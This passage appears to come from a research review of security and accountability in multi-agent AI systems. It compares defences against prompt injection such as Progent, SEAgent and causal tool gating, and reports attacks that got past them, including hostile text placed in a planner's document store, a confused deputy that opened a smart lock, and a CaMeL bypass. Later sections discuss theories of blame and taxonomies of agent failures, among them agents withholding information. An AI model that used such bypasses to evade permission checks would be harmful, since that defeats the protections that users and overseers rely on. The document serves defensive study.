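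On AgentDojo, the average task took 8.9 seconds with PFI and 5.5 seconds without it. On a smaller set of command-line tasks, the time rose from 3.2 seconds to 9.9, partly because the trusted agent kept trying new commands when the untrusted agent failed to answer. An increase of 63%, as on AgentDojo, would lengthen the 23-minute chair purchase to about 38 minutes, which is how long one unprotected agent would take. This is a weak argument for using one agent, because that agent would read the same price lists and need the same protection.

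### Progent: rules for each task

Progent's rules specify which tools an agent may call and with which arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. As the agent works, the model can propose changes to the rules.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to order from the supplier named in the finance director's email. The first rules allow the agent only to open that email. Once the agent knows the supplier's name, the model can propose adding permission to open the supplier's price list. A later change might restrict the order form to 500 chairs. If A(P) is the set of calls that the current rules P allow, Progent applies new rules P′ automatically only when

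A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A program called a solver checks this condition. Restricting the order form passes the check, but opening a new price list fails and needs approval, so a planted instruction can't widen the agent's permissions unnoticed.

In the main experiment, Shi, He and colleagues set Progent to approve every widening of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing. The fall in successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% therefore came from the rules that the model wrote. The first set of rules, without later changes, reduced successful attacks to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first rules and every widening, no attack succeeded.

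Rules limiting the arguments an agent could pass to a tool worked better than rules allowing or blocking whole tools. Under a simpler defence, in which a model chose the necessary tools beforehand and removed the rest, more attacks succeeded and agents completed fewer tasks. An agent needs the mail tool to answer a legitimate email, but without limits on the recipient, the tool also lets it write to anyone.

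On ASB, a second benchmark with ten scenarios, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining successful attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. Hand-written rules stopped these attacks too, but the people who wrote the rules knew which tools to trust.

Progent checks only tool calls. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that this does not address attacks on an agent's text output. For example, a planted instruction could make the reader for supplier B report a lower price without using a forbidden tool.

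### SEAgent: following information to its destination

SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which fixed rules determine where information may flow. While the agents work, it builds a graph whose arrows show how information passes between users, agents, tools and databases. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is trustworthy and private.

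One SEAgent rule blocks an action if a path through any number of agents leads from a tool that returns unfiltered outside text to a tool that makes a sensitive change. SEAgent allows any action that no rule matches, so a missing rule can let a harmful action through. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the opposite, a fail-safe default that denies any action not explicitly allowed, and Progent follows it.

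Like any strict use of untrusted labels, this rule would block the chair purchase unless the firm used SEAgent's option to ask the manager instead of refusing.

Ji and colleagues used AgentDojo to test attacks and API-Bank, a set of 214 tasks with 52 tools, to test usefulness. Their results therefore don't show how many AgentDojo tasks an agent can still complete under the rules that stop the attacks. On API-Bank, SEAgent wrongly refused none of the tasks that needed one or two tools. It wrongly refused two tasks that needed three or more, about 5% of that group. In both tasks, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

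To avoid these refusals, Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this change would also let an attacker's text through.

The times in the table come from a version of SEAgent without its memory component, which carries selected information from one request to the next. With that component, short tasks took 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as they did without SEAgent.

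### Causal gating: hiding dangerous tools

Iyer and Babu limit what an agent can see. For each tool, their system records what facts the tool needs, what facts it produces, how risky it is, and which authorizations it requires. It plans a route to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step:

Vₜ = {tools in Fₜ that are low-risk, or whose authorizations are all in sₜ}.

Fₜ contains the tools that could carry out the next step, and sₜ contains the facts established so far. A buyer agent would not see the order form until the manager's approval of the order was on record. If an authorization is missing, the system shows a tool that can obtain it, or stops and asks for help.

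The system prefers the route with the lowest total score. Each step's score is a base value plus a risk penalty, which is λ times 0, 1 or 4 for a low-, medium- or high-risk tool. With λ at 2, a high-risk step with a base value of 1 scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, so the system prefers a longer safe route. With λ at 0.5, it sometimes chose a dangerous shortcut and the gate then withheld the tool, which caused half of the tasks that needed authorization to fail.

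Iyer and Babu tested the system on RiskGate, a benchmark they built with 100 simulated tools. They first used a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the tool the instruction required. When all the tools were visible, every attack succeeded. A filter that showed only the tools needed for the next step, but ignored risk, reduced the success rate to 25%, and gating reduced it to zero. That last result doesn't depend on a model's good judgement, because the scripted agent never resists an attack.

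Iyer and Babu then repeated the comparison between the filter and gating with seven real models, including Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon's Nova models. Every model's result was 25% with the filter and zero with gating. The 25% corresponds to the 20 of 80 test tasks that they designed with a dangerous shortcut. The test also forced most models to choose a tool from a very short list, which may explain why they all behaved alike. These results are good evidence that an agent can't use a tool it doesn't have, but weak evidence about how often real agents need this protection.

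The authorizations have to come from trustworthy steps. When Iyer and Babu let planted text create an authorization, the attack success rate returned to 25%. Their own list also lets the file reader establish approval to delete a file, which is a much weaker check than asking a person.

### Tests with several agents

Few of these experiments test restrictions between agents. Parisel observes that systems such as PFI and Progent focus mainly on individual agents, and Iyer and Babu leave teams of agents to future work. PFI has two agents that exchange data in a restricted form, and it completed fewer tasks and took longer, which is some evidence of how such a restriction affects performance. But PFI was tested only with a lead agent that sends queries to helpers.

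Shi, He and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo to work with existing agent frameworks, and report that Progent protected multi-agent systems too. However, Progent doesn't restrict the messages agents send each other. In the earlier example of a contracts agent that reveals a discount to a mail agent, Progent could stop the mail agent from writing to the wrong supplier, but the discount would still reach the mail agent.

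SEAgent tracks messages between agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated a confused deputy attack in which a third-party search agent, with no access to a smart lock, sent the lock's agent a request to open the front door. The lock agent carried out the request. SEAgent blocked the same request because the path to the lock began at an unverified agent. Ji and colleagues tested only this one case because they found no large benchmark for such attacks.

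The SEAgent tests also included larger teams, with nine agents on 30 travel tasks and five agents on 30 mortgage tasks. Teams with SEAgent met 74% of the goals in the travel tasks and 63% in the mortgage tasks, compared with 72% and 52% for teams without it. SEAgent was not enforcing its security rules in these runs, so the rules could not have caused the gain or led to a wrongful refusal. The gain may have come from SEAgent's memory component. SEAgent's checks took only 3 to 6 milliseconds on average.

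*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a system that restricts delegation inside a coding assistant. Before the agents read any project files, CapScope limits the authority available for the whole task, and subagents can receive only authority within that limit. The agent that delegates a subtask also proposes the permissions for it, so a misled agent might ask for more than the subtask needs. A test of CapScope should therefore measure how much unnecessary authority subagents receive, as well as whether they stay within the limit.

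*ToolMinimize* (2026) tests a system that removes unnecessary private data from what agents send. Only 15 of the 90 test scenarios involve data passing between agents. The tests also use scripts that imitate the typical behavior of four models, not the models themselves, so they can't show how a real agent would react to a message with information missing.

These experiments give designers of agent teams no good estimate of how often a limit on communication between agents blocks a message the team needs, or of how the delay grows with the number of agents.

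### Attackers who adapt

The benchmarks use fixed attacks, while a real attacker can study a defence and look for a way around it. The difference shows in the results for IsolateGPT, an older defence that gives each application its own isolated agent under a central planner. Ji and colleagues found that only 0.8% of AgentDojo's attacks succeeded against it, but between 43% and 55% of attacks succeeded when they put hostile text in a document store that the planner consulted. Kim, Choi and Lee, who used their own implementation of IsolateGPT, found at least one successful attack on 72% of tasks once they included misleading data.

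A designer who saw only the AgentDojo result would have thought IsolateGPT was nearly secure. Both groups were promoting a competing system and so had a reason to look for weaknesses in IsolateGPT, but a real attacker would also look for them. Nobody with the same motive has tested the four newer defences in these papers, so the results for those defences probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

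Ji and colleagues also bypassed CaMeL, a defence that plans every step before reading outside text. A planted message left the planned steps unchanged but changed which person the system would admit to a house. Del Rosario and colleagues had described this weakness in plan-then-execute designs.

Fixed attacks also become easier to resist as models improve. In Progent's tests without a defence, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against GPT-4o and 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4. Progent reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.5%. Most of the large falls in the table were measured on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a firm using a current model would probably see a smaller absolute improvement against the same attacks. New attacks could raise the success rate without a defence again.

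### Policies made for the test

A rule can stop every attack in a benchmark because its author knows the benchmark. Kim, Choi and Lee inspected all 75 tools in their two benchmarks and decided by hand which data to trust. They trusted private files, company email addresses, every government and university website, and some senders and sites chosen to give the test a mix of trusted and untrusted data. A firm with different tools would have to make these decisions again, and any compromised university page would count as trusted.

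SEAgent reduces the work of labelling by having a model propose labels that people then correct. In Progent, a model writes the rules, which makes it easier to cover new tasks, but models make mistakes. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model more cautious would not fix both errors.

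*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) is designed to confine an agent without hand-written policies or reliance on a model. It uses the permissions that online services already define, in which a broad permission such as access to all files contains narrower ones. An optimization program then picks the set of permissions with the lowest penalty that still allows the task.

More than one set of permissions may have the lowest cost. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds that MiniScope does not discuss this possibility. For example, an agent might be able to learn a delivery date from either the manager's email or the manager's calendar. Neither permission includes the other, so someone has to decide which is more sensitive before it is clear which one "least privilege" allows.

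### Wrongful refusals and requests for approval

These papers vary in how thoroughly they measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users. Kim, Choi and Lee report that PFI raised no false alerts, but they count an alert as correct whenever untrusted data reaches a privileged operation, even if the data is accurate and the user wants the operation to go ahead. An accurate price from supplier B would therefore trigger an alert that counts as correct, and the manager would still have to deal with it.

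PFI raised 1.49 alerts per AgentDojo task, compared with 4.11 for a system that asked about every tool call. In Progent, 6% of policy updates widened an agent's permissions and needed approval. That percentage can't be compared with PFI's alerts per task without knowing how many updates a task involves.

The quality of the approvals is also uncertain. Progent achieved its best result when a person reviewed the rules during a security experiment. Kim, Choi and Lee acknowledge that ordinary users may approve alerts blindly for convenience.

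## How responsibility can be divided in theory

Suppose the chair order left out supplier B's freight charge, and the purchasing manager approved it without opening the price list. Most people at the firm would probably blame the manager.

The orchestrator could be responsible for everything it delegated, or each agent could be responsible for its own role. Or perhaps only people and organizations can be responsible for anything, and an agent is merely where a fault occurred. These views conflict less than they seem to, because "responsible" has different senses in them.

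### The orchestrator answers for everything it delegates

Under one rule, an agent that delegates work still owes the result to whoever gave it the task. The rule combines role responsibility with accountability. Tomašev and colleagues apply it to chains of delegation. If A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, B has to verify C's part and can't escape accountability to A by blaming C.

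The best argument for this rule is that the orchestrator has the most control. It decided how to split the purchase, wrote the reader's instructions and accepted the reader's report. It also saw all three forms, so it could have noticed that only supplier B's showed no freight charge. If the plan assigned a necessary check to no agent, the orchestrator is responsible for that check by default.

An orchestrator may control less than its position suggests. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that an orchestrator has nominal authority but sees little of its subagents' reasoning, while a subagent controls its own step but lacks the wider context. The orchestrator in the chair purchase can't open the price lists, so it could notice if the freight field were empty, but not if the number in it were wrong.

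Accountability also requires someone who can bear the consequences. If A and B are companies, B can pay for the loss. But an orchestrator inside the firm's own software has no money or job to lose, so the rule only determines which part of the system must recheck the work and alert a person.

### Each agent answers for its role

Under role responsibility, the reader agent is responsible for the accuracy of its form, the analyst for the comparison, and the buyer for placing the order as approved. An agent's causal contribution is evidence of whether it failed in its role.

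The main advantage of dividing responsibility is precision. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), the political theorist Dennis Thompson recommends describing an outcome as specifically as possible before looking for someone responsible. It may be impossible to find one person who caused all the environmental harm from an oil spill, but easier to find who skipped the usual safety precautions while drilling the well. Similarly, an overpayment by the firm has many causes, but a missing freight charge on the form for supplier B can be traced to one role, whose instructions can then be changed. Narrow permissions also help, because an agent that can do only a few things can cause only a few kinds of fault.

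However, a fault may fall outside every agent's role. Perhaps the reader's instructions didn't mention freight, and the analyst's job was to compare whatever totals it received. Then every agent did what its role required, and the order was still wrong. The firm can add a role for checking freight, but only after someone has thought of the problem.

### Only people and organizations can answer

On one view, an AI agent can be causally responsible for a loss, as a faulty brake can, but only people and organizations can be morally responsible or accountable. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that what looks like a machine's agency is human agency delegated to it. Talk of autonomous machines makes the institutions that run them seem less responsible.

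There is also a practical reason to hold people and organizations responsible rather than agents. A reader agent can't compensate the firm or worry about being dismissed. Changing its instructions is a repair that a person has to decide to make. Any penalty on an agent would affect only the people and organizations behind it, so this argument works whether or not a language model could ever be a moral agent.

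Several people and organizations could be held responsible for an agent's action. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) considers the agent's owner, the user who triggered the action, the organization that deployed the system, and the developers of a framework that gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer's command line. It concludes that responsibility in such systems is neither clearly attributable nor enforceable under current designs.

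The view that only people and organizations can answer for what a system does seems right about accountability and, at least for current agents, about moral responsibility. The other two views are still useful as rules for organizing the work inside a system. A firm can require its orchestrator to check every form and its readers to fill in every field, while a person remains accountable for both, though deciding which person is the harder problem.

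### Many hands

Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, which makes it hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Many people likewise contributed to the chair purchase, even without counting the agents. One employee wrote the reader's instructions, another designed a form without a required freight field, and a director may have told managers to approve orders within a minute. Another company supplied the language model.

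One common response is to blame the person at the top. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, objects that a leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and that the search for other contributors often stops there. If a firm always blamed the orchestrator, its search could likewise stop before anyone found the missing field. Another response is to hold only the organization responsible, but then everyone in it is equally to blame or equally excused, whatever they did.

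Thompson prefers to judge individuals by two criteria. A person is responsible for an outcome insofar as their act or omission was a cause of it, and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. He also limits the excuses that these criteria allow:

- Ignorance is no excuse if it was negligent. An executive need not have foreseen one worker's particular lapse, only that mistakes of that kind were probable. A manager who uses the purchasing system can't know which charge a reader will miss, but should know that summaries leave things out.
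- "I had no choice" usually means that the person had only unpleasant options, and they still answer for choosing between them. Perhaps regulators had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could have insisted on more spending on safety.

Even after an inquiry has assigned all the individual blame it can, the harm may be much larger than anyone's mistake. Thompson therefore wants organizations to appoint people to watch for structural defects and correct them. If these overseers fail, they are clearly to blame for the next disaster. He concedes the irony that this involves more people, though their duties are better defined. The overseers also need to be both independent and well informed, which can be difficult because the people who know an organization best are often close to the colleagues they would have to criticize.

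The official inquiry into the September 11, 2001 attacks shows why details about individuals matter even if nobody wants to punish them. The commission deliberately avoided blaming individuals, and its report used phrases such as "information was not shared". Thompson objects that such a phrase doesn't identify who should have shared the information, so nobody can tell which job to redesign. A report on the chair purchase that said only that freight "was omitted" would have the same defect. The firm could instead name one employee who is responsible for the form and the instructions, compares a sample of forms with the price lists each month, and can stop the system.

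In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) argue that it is premature to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in principle. They also reject the claim that a group can be morally responsible for an outcome when none of its members are. If they are right, a firm that can't find a responsible person should question its analysis before concluding that no individual is responsible.

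Responsibility is harder to assign in a multi-agent system than in a human organization, where the chain of command determines who is ultimately responsible. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* argues that multi-agent systems lack this safeguard, and that an investigator has to trace a decision through designers, operators, orchestrators and subagents. *Auditable Agents* (2026) notes that even a log can mislead, since it may record which agent made a call but not which agent started the task.

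### The responsibility gap

With many hands there are too many candidates for blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with machines that learn, there may be none. His argument has three steps:

1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they are capable of predicting its behaviour.
2. Nobody can, even in principle, predict the behaviour of an autonomous machine that learns.
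3. Therefore the maker and operator cannot be morally responsible or liable for what it does.

Society could stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic. Otherwise it faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

The first step is the easiest to dispute. Thompson's standard for ignorance requires people to foresee the kind of mistake, not the particular one. Suppose the firm tests its readers and finds that 3 forms in 100 lack a charge. It can't predict which forms will be faulty next year, but it can expect about 15 in 500 and decide whether to check the forms. If it buys without checking, it has knowingly accepted those errors.

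*Asymmetric Communication* acknowledges that delegating carries higher stakes when a system may act long before a person looks at what it has done, but argues that the system still acts under a delegation that a person or institution chose to make.

Matthias's second step also needs adjustment for today's agents. A language model usually doesn't learn permanently while it works, so its maker can test the same model the customer will use. Its behaviour is still hard to predict, because it depends on everything in its context, including messages from other agents and text from strangers. A team of agents that each passed their own tests could still fail in a way that nobody tested for.

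These replies narrow the responsibility gap but may not close it. If an agent makes a kind of error that no reasonable test would have revealed, perhaps nobody deserves moral blame. The firm can still owe its customers an explanation and a remedy. Matthias extends his conclusion to liability, but the law can require payment even when nobody is to blame, and whether it should is a legal question.

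### Blame falling on the nearest human

When control is unclear, people may also blame someone who had very little of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, which protects the technology's reputation and the people who designed and managed it.

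One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

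Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the blame focused on them when other people had shaped what they could know and do. Designers had left out the indicator, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that led to the shutdown but kept the reactor running. She sees the same pattern in the case of a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. When Elish wrote, the safety driver faced possible criminal charges despite having limited control over the car's behaviour.

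The purchasing manager could end up in the same position. Suppose 60 approval requests arrive in an hour and each shows only a supplier and a total. The manager has a minute for each and can't see whether freight is missing. The firm can truthfully say that a person approved every order, but the manager had little chance of stopping a bad one. Blaming the manager for a missed charge would be much fairer if six requests arrived an hour, each with a link to the right page of the price list.

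Tomašev and colleagues also warn against adding people to a delegation chain just to absorb liability. They propose keeping approval easy for routine requests but making it harder when the system is uncertain, for instance by requiring the person to give a reason. They add that if agents do all the routine work, people can lose the skills they need to judge the rare difficult cases for which they are accountable.

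### Keeping accountability in a long chain

Tomašev and colleagues propose several ways to prevent responsibility from disappearing as agents pass work on. One concerns what researchers on organizations call a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that an employee who accepts a manager's authority carries out without question. An AI agent has a similar zone, because it usually complies with any request that doesn't break one of its safety rules.

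A small misunderstanding can spread through a long chain if agents don't question the requests they receive. Suppose the manager wants the cheapest way to get 500 chairs delivered. The orchestrator tells the reader agent to find the lowest price, and the reader agent reports a price that excludes freight. No agent has broken a rule, but the request has changed slightly at each step. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and challenge it or ask a person. This would help only if the agent recognizes the ambiguity, and a model that is overconfident or eager to please may not. Each question also delays the job if other work has to wait for the answer.

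They also borrow the idea of span of control, the number of workers one manager can effectively supervise. They give no general number, because it depends on the task and the cost of mistakes. For example, if each agent sends four reports an hour and a careful check takes three minutes, each agent needs 12 minutes of supervision per hour. A person could check at most five agents, with no time for anything else. An orchestrator reads faster than a person, but its time and context are also limited. If it supervises too many subagents to check their work properly, holding it accountable for all of that work becomes a formality.

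#### Signed reports

When agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A often can't monitor C directly. C may be another company's agent, and B may keep its supplier confidential. Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C, write a report on its performance, sign the report cryptographically and send it to A. When B delivers the finished work, it also passes on C's signed statement. A then has to check B's work and B's ability to check C.

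A signature shows who sent a report and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the report is true. Even the sender's identity is uncertain if nobody else has vouched for it. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) describes a protocol that, for this reason, treats claimed and attested identities differently.

Suppose C fills in 1,000 forms and 100 contain an error. If B catches 80 of these and passes every correct form, it signs 920 forms, of which 20, or about 2.2%, are wrong. If B can't check the forms and signs them all, 10% are wrong. The signatures look the same to A in both cases. Adding another agent that only checks B's signature doesn't remove any errors.

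B may be unable to check because of limits on what it can read, as with the orchestrator in the chair purchase. The firm could add a separate checker that opens only the cited page and returns "match" or "no match". This keeps most of the protection those limits provide, but someone has to build and test the checker.

Tomašev and colleagues recognize that A must be able to trust B's checking, and suggest that an independent party certify it. Certification can show that B's method usually works, but not that B applied it properly to a particular form. They also want a system to delegate only work whose result someone can verify, and to keep dividing a task until someone can verify each part. This works for a price or for code with tests. It is harder with a question such as which chairs employees will find comfortable, because dividing that question doesn't produce an answer that anyone can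 check.

#### Where liability stops passing down

If every agent can pass a claim to the next one, the firm at the start of a long chain may find that nobody can pay. To prevent this, Tomašev and colleagues propose contractual stopping points, which they call liability firebreaks, where an agent must either accept full liability or ask a person. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that can't be undone, such as payments.

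An agent that accepts full liability is in effect selling insurance, so the company behind it will need to charge for the risk. If there is a 1% chance that a £45,000 order will be worthless, the expected loss is £450. The company can set a sensible price only if it can estimate that chance, which requires the ability to check the work of the agents below its own. If it can't, stopping to ask is safer but slows the purchase.

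In this scheme, an agent's work counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within an agreed period. If a challenge succeeds, the agent can lose its deposit, but an error that appears after that period harms only its reputation. If the challenge period is a week and the freight invoice arrives after a month, the firm gets nothing from the deposit.

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* includes a formal method for dividing responsibility for errors among specific agents in a chain. This could help engineers decide what to repair, but a firm that loses money because of an error would still rather be owed the full amount by one company than a share by each of several agents.

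### Three reviewers and a wrong order

A firm might try to prevent bad orders by adding reviewers. Suppose three reviewers, either agents or people, decide on each order by majority vote, and all three approve a wrong order. Each can say that the order would have gone through anyway, because changing one vote would still have left a 2–1 majority. Thompson discusses this excuse as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". If it excuses one reviewer, it excuses all of them, and nobody is responsible for the order even though it needed a majority of their votes.

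Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), solve this with a measure of causal responsibility. For a given action, they find k, the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. The degree of responsibility is then

1/(k + 1).

An action's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the action. The degree is 0 if no set of changes would do this. In an election won 11–0, five other people would have to change their votes before one person's vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1.

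For the three reviewers, the result depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Vote to approve | Each approver | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 3–0 | 1/2 | – |
| Majority | 2–1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any reviewer can veto | 3–0 | 1 | – |

Suppose three reviewers vote on an order, and k is the number of other reviewers who would have to change sides before a given approval became decisive. Under majority rule, k is 1 after a 3–0 vote. After a 2–1 vote, k is 0 because either approver could have stopped the order alone. If any reviewer can veto the order, k is 0 even after a 3–0 vote.

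These degrees of responsibility are not shares of the loss, because they need not add up to 1. They add up to 1.5 in the 3–0 majority vote, and to 3 when each voter has a veto. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability.

Adding reviewers under majority rule lowers each reviewer's degree of responsibility further. If an odd number n of reviewers all approve, each has a degree of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/3 for five reviewers and 1/6 for eleven. The order is just as wrong, but each reviewer can more plausibly claim that their own vote made little difference. Giving every reviewer a veto avoids this, because each approver's degree stays at 1 however many reviewers there are.

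Chockler and Halpern also use low degrees of responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. A system can keep working when one part fails if no part has a high degree of responsibility for the good outcome. The same redundancy also makes a bad outcome harder to prevent. If three reviewers voted 3–0 for the wrong order, one of them couldn't stop the order by changing their vote.

Extra reviewers can still prevent mistakes. If each reviewer independently misses 20% of wrong orders, a single reviewer lets through 20%, a majority vote of three lets through 10.4%, and three reviewers who can each veto an order let through 0.8%. But vetoes also block more good orders. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of good orders, a majority vote rejects 0.7% and the veto rule rejects 14.3%.

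Those figures assume that the reviewers err independently. If all three are copies of one model and read the same faulty summary, they may all miss the same error, and three reviewers would be little better than one. If correcting the summary would have changed all three votes, its omission has a degree of responsibility of 1, while each approval has a degree of 1/2. The firm would then gain more from improving the summary or letting one reviewer read the price list than from adding a fourth vote.

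If two of three reviewers always vote alike, the third never changes the outcome under majority rule. Its degree of responsibility depends on what the modeller assumes about the pair, because Chockler and Halpern allow a modeller to exclude situations that couldn't really happen. If the modeller assumes the pair can never disagree, the third reviewer's degree is 0. If the modeller assumes they could, its degree after a 3–0 vote is 1/2.

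### Why causal degree does not settle blame

Chockler and Halpern treat blame separately from responsibility, because blame depends on what someone knew before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which. The one with live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each thinks he is equally likely to have the live bullets, each has degree of blame 1/10.

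Formally, the degree of blame is the expected degree of responsibility over the situations s that the person considered possible:

blame = Σ responsibility(s) × probability(s).

Suppose a manager on the review panel believes there is a 2% chance that the order is wrong and expects both colleagues to approve it. If it is wrong, the manager's degree of responsibility will be 1/2, so the degree of blame is 0.02 × 1/2 = 0.01. If the manager should have opened the price list, and would then have known that the order was wrong, the degree of blame based on what the manager should have known is 1/2, fifty times as high.

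The formula doesn't specify which figure to use. Chockler and Halpern give a similar example of a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, although the medical literature documents this well. They note that legal theories differ on whether the relevant knowledge is what a person actually knew, what they should have known, or what they knew afterwards.

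Even the degree of blame omits things that matter morally. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives a person had. A reviewer who misread a number could have the same causal degree as one who took a bribe from supplier B, or one who approved the order because rejecting it would have left a hospital without beds.

Whether a reviewer should have opened the price list depends on their role, their access and the time they had. A firm that wants to hold reviewers to the higher standard can state in advance which pages they must read and give them enough time to read them.

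## How well a failure can be traced to one agent

Dividing responsibility for a bad chair order requires knowing what each agent received, decided and passed on. The firm needs a log of the run and a method for finding the step that caused the loss. Researchers call finding that step failure attribution, and they have tested how well people and language models do it.

### What the log has to contain

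Suppose the log shows only that the reader for supplier B reported £90 a chair and that the analyst then chose B. The reader may have misread a price of £110, or the file tool may have returned last year's price list and the reader may have copied the price correctly. The firm can tell which happened only if the log also contains what the reader received.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 220 failed runs with complete logs. For each step, the logs record which agent acted, all the text in its context, what it wrote, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The data for each run also includes the task, each agent's instructions and tools, and the system's design and code.

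Chen and colleagues then measured how much it helps to include the agents' inputs and a description of the system in the log. With the full log, a model that could search it named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without that information, it scored 54% and 17%. They report a 76% gain for steps, which is relative to the 17% score and equals 13 percentage points.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most diagnostic methods don't use the topology either, although an agent can't have ignored a message it had no way of receiving. A complete log also contains every confidential price any agent read, so the firm has to restrict access to the log as carefully as access to the contracts.

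An apparent failure may not be an agent's fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends first ruling out a faulty test, a broken tool or a badly specified task. People seem able to make this distinction reliably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of software tasks, their agreement reached a kappa of 0.929, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The best automated judge reached 0.833, while weaker models too often attributed an agent's failure to the task.

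### Fourteen types of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents MAST, the best-known classification of these failures. Six experts read logs from existing multi-agent systems and grouped the problems they found, without starting from a fixed list of categories. To test the definitions, annotators labelled the same logs independently, discussed their disagreements, revised the definitions and repeated the process with new logs. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88. A language model given the final definitions agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.77. It then labelled a larger collection of 1,642 logs from seven systems.

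| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
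| Checking the result | 23.5% | Incorrect checking (9.1%), missing or incomplete checking (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The percentages add up to about 100, so they are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several. The systems studied used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may repeat themselves less often.

A reader agent that sees a freight charge and leaves it out is withholding information, the rarest failure in the table. It may rank so low partly because omissions are hard to notice in a log. Missing and incorrect checks were about twenty times as common, at 17.3% combined.

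These counts come from reading what agents did, whereas Kim and colleagues derived their error factors from token patterns. The counts help in deciding what to improve in a system, but a label such as "incomplete checking" doesn't show which agent caused the failure or whether the run would have succeeded with a proper check.

### Naming the agent and the step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, asks for exactly that. It contains 184 logs of failed runs, some from agent teams that a program assembled and some from a team that people designed. Experts marked one decisive error in each. If Z = 1 means that a run fails, the decisive step is

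i* = min { i : Z = 0 after correcting step i and letting the run continue }.

The responsible agent is the one that made the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a log in which a web agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*. Experts marked step 16 as the error, although the wrong answer, five shared films instead of six, appeared only at step 19.

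The benchmark was used to test three ways of asking a model to find the decisive error. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it is shown one more step at a time until it reports a decisive error. In binary search, it repeatedly picks the half of the remaining log that it judges to contain the error. In 2025, the best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

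Those scores are now out of date. Deng and colleagues tested the same three methods and their own system, DeFA, with newer models. DeFA first uses a model to map which earlier steps each step took information from. It then marks suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and what it affected, and chooses between them. The table gives the results with GLM-5.2, the model DeFA did best with.

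| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Step-by-step | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Binary search | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

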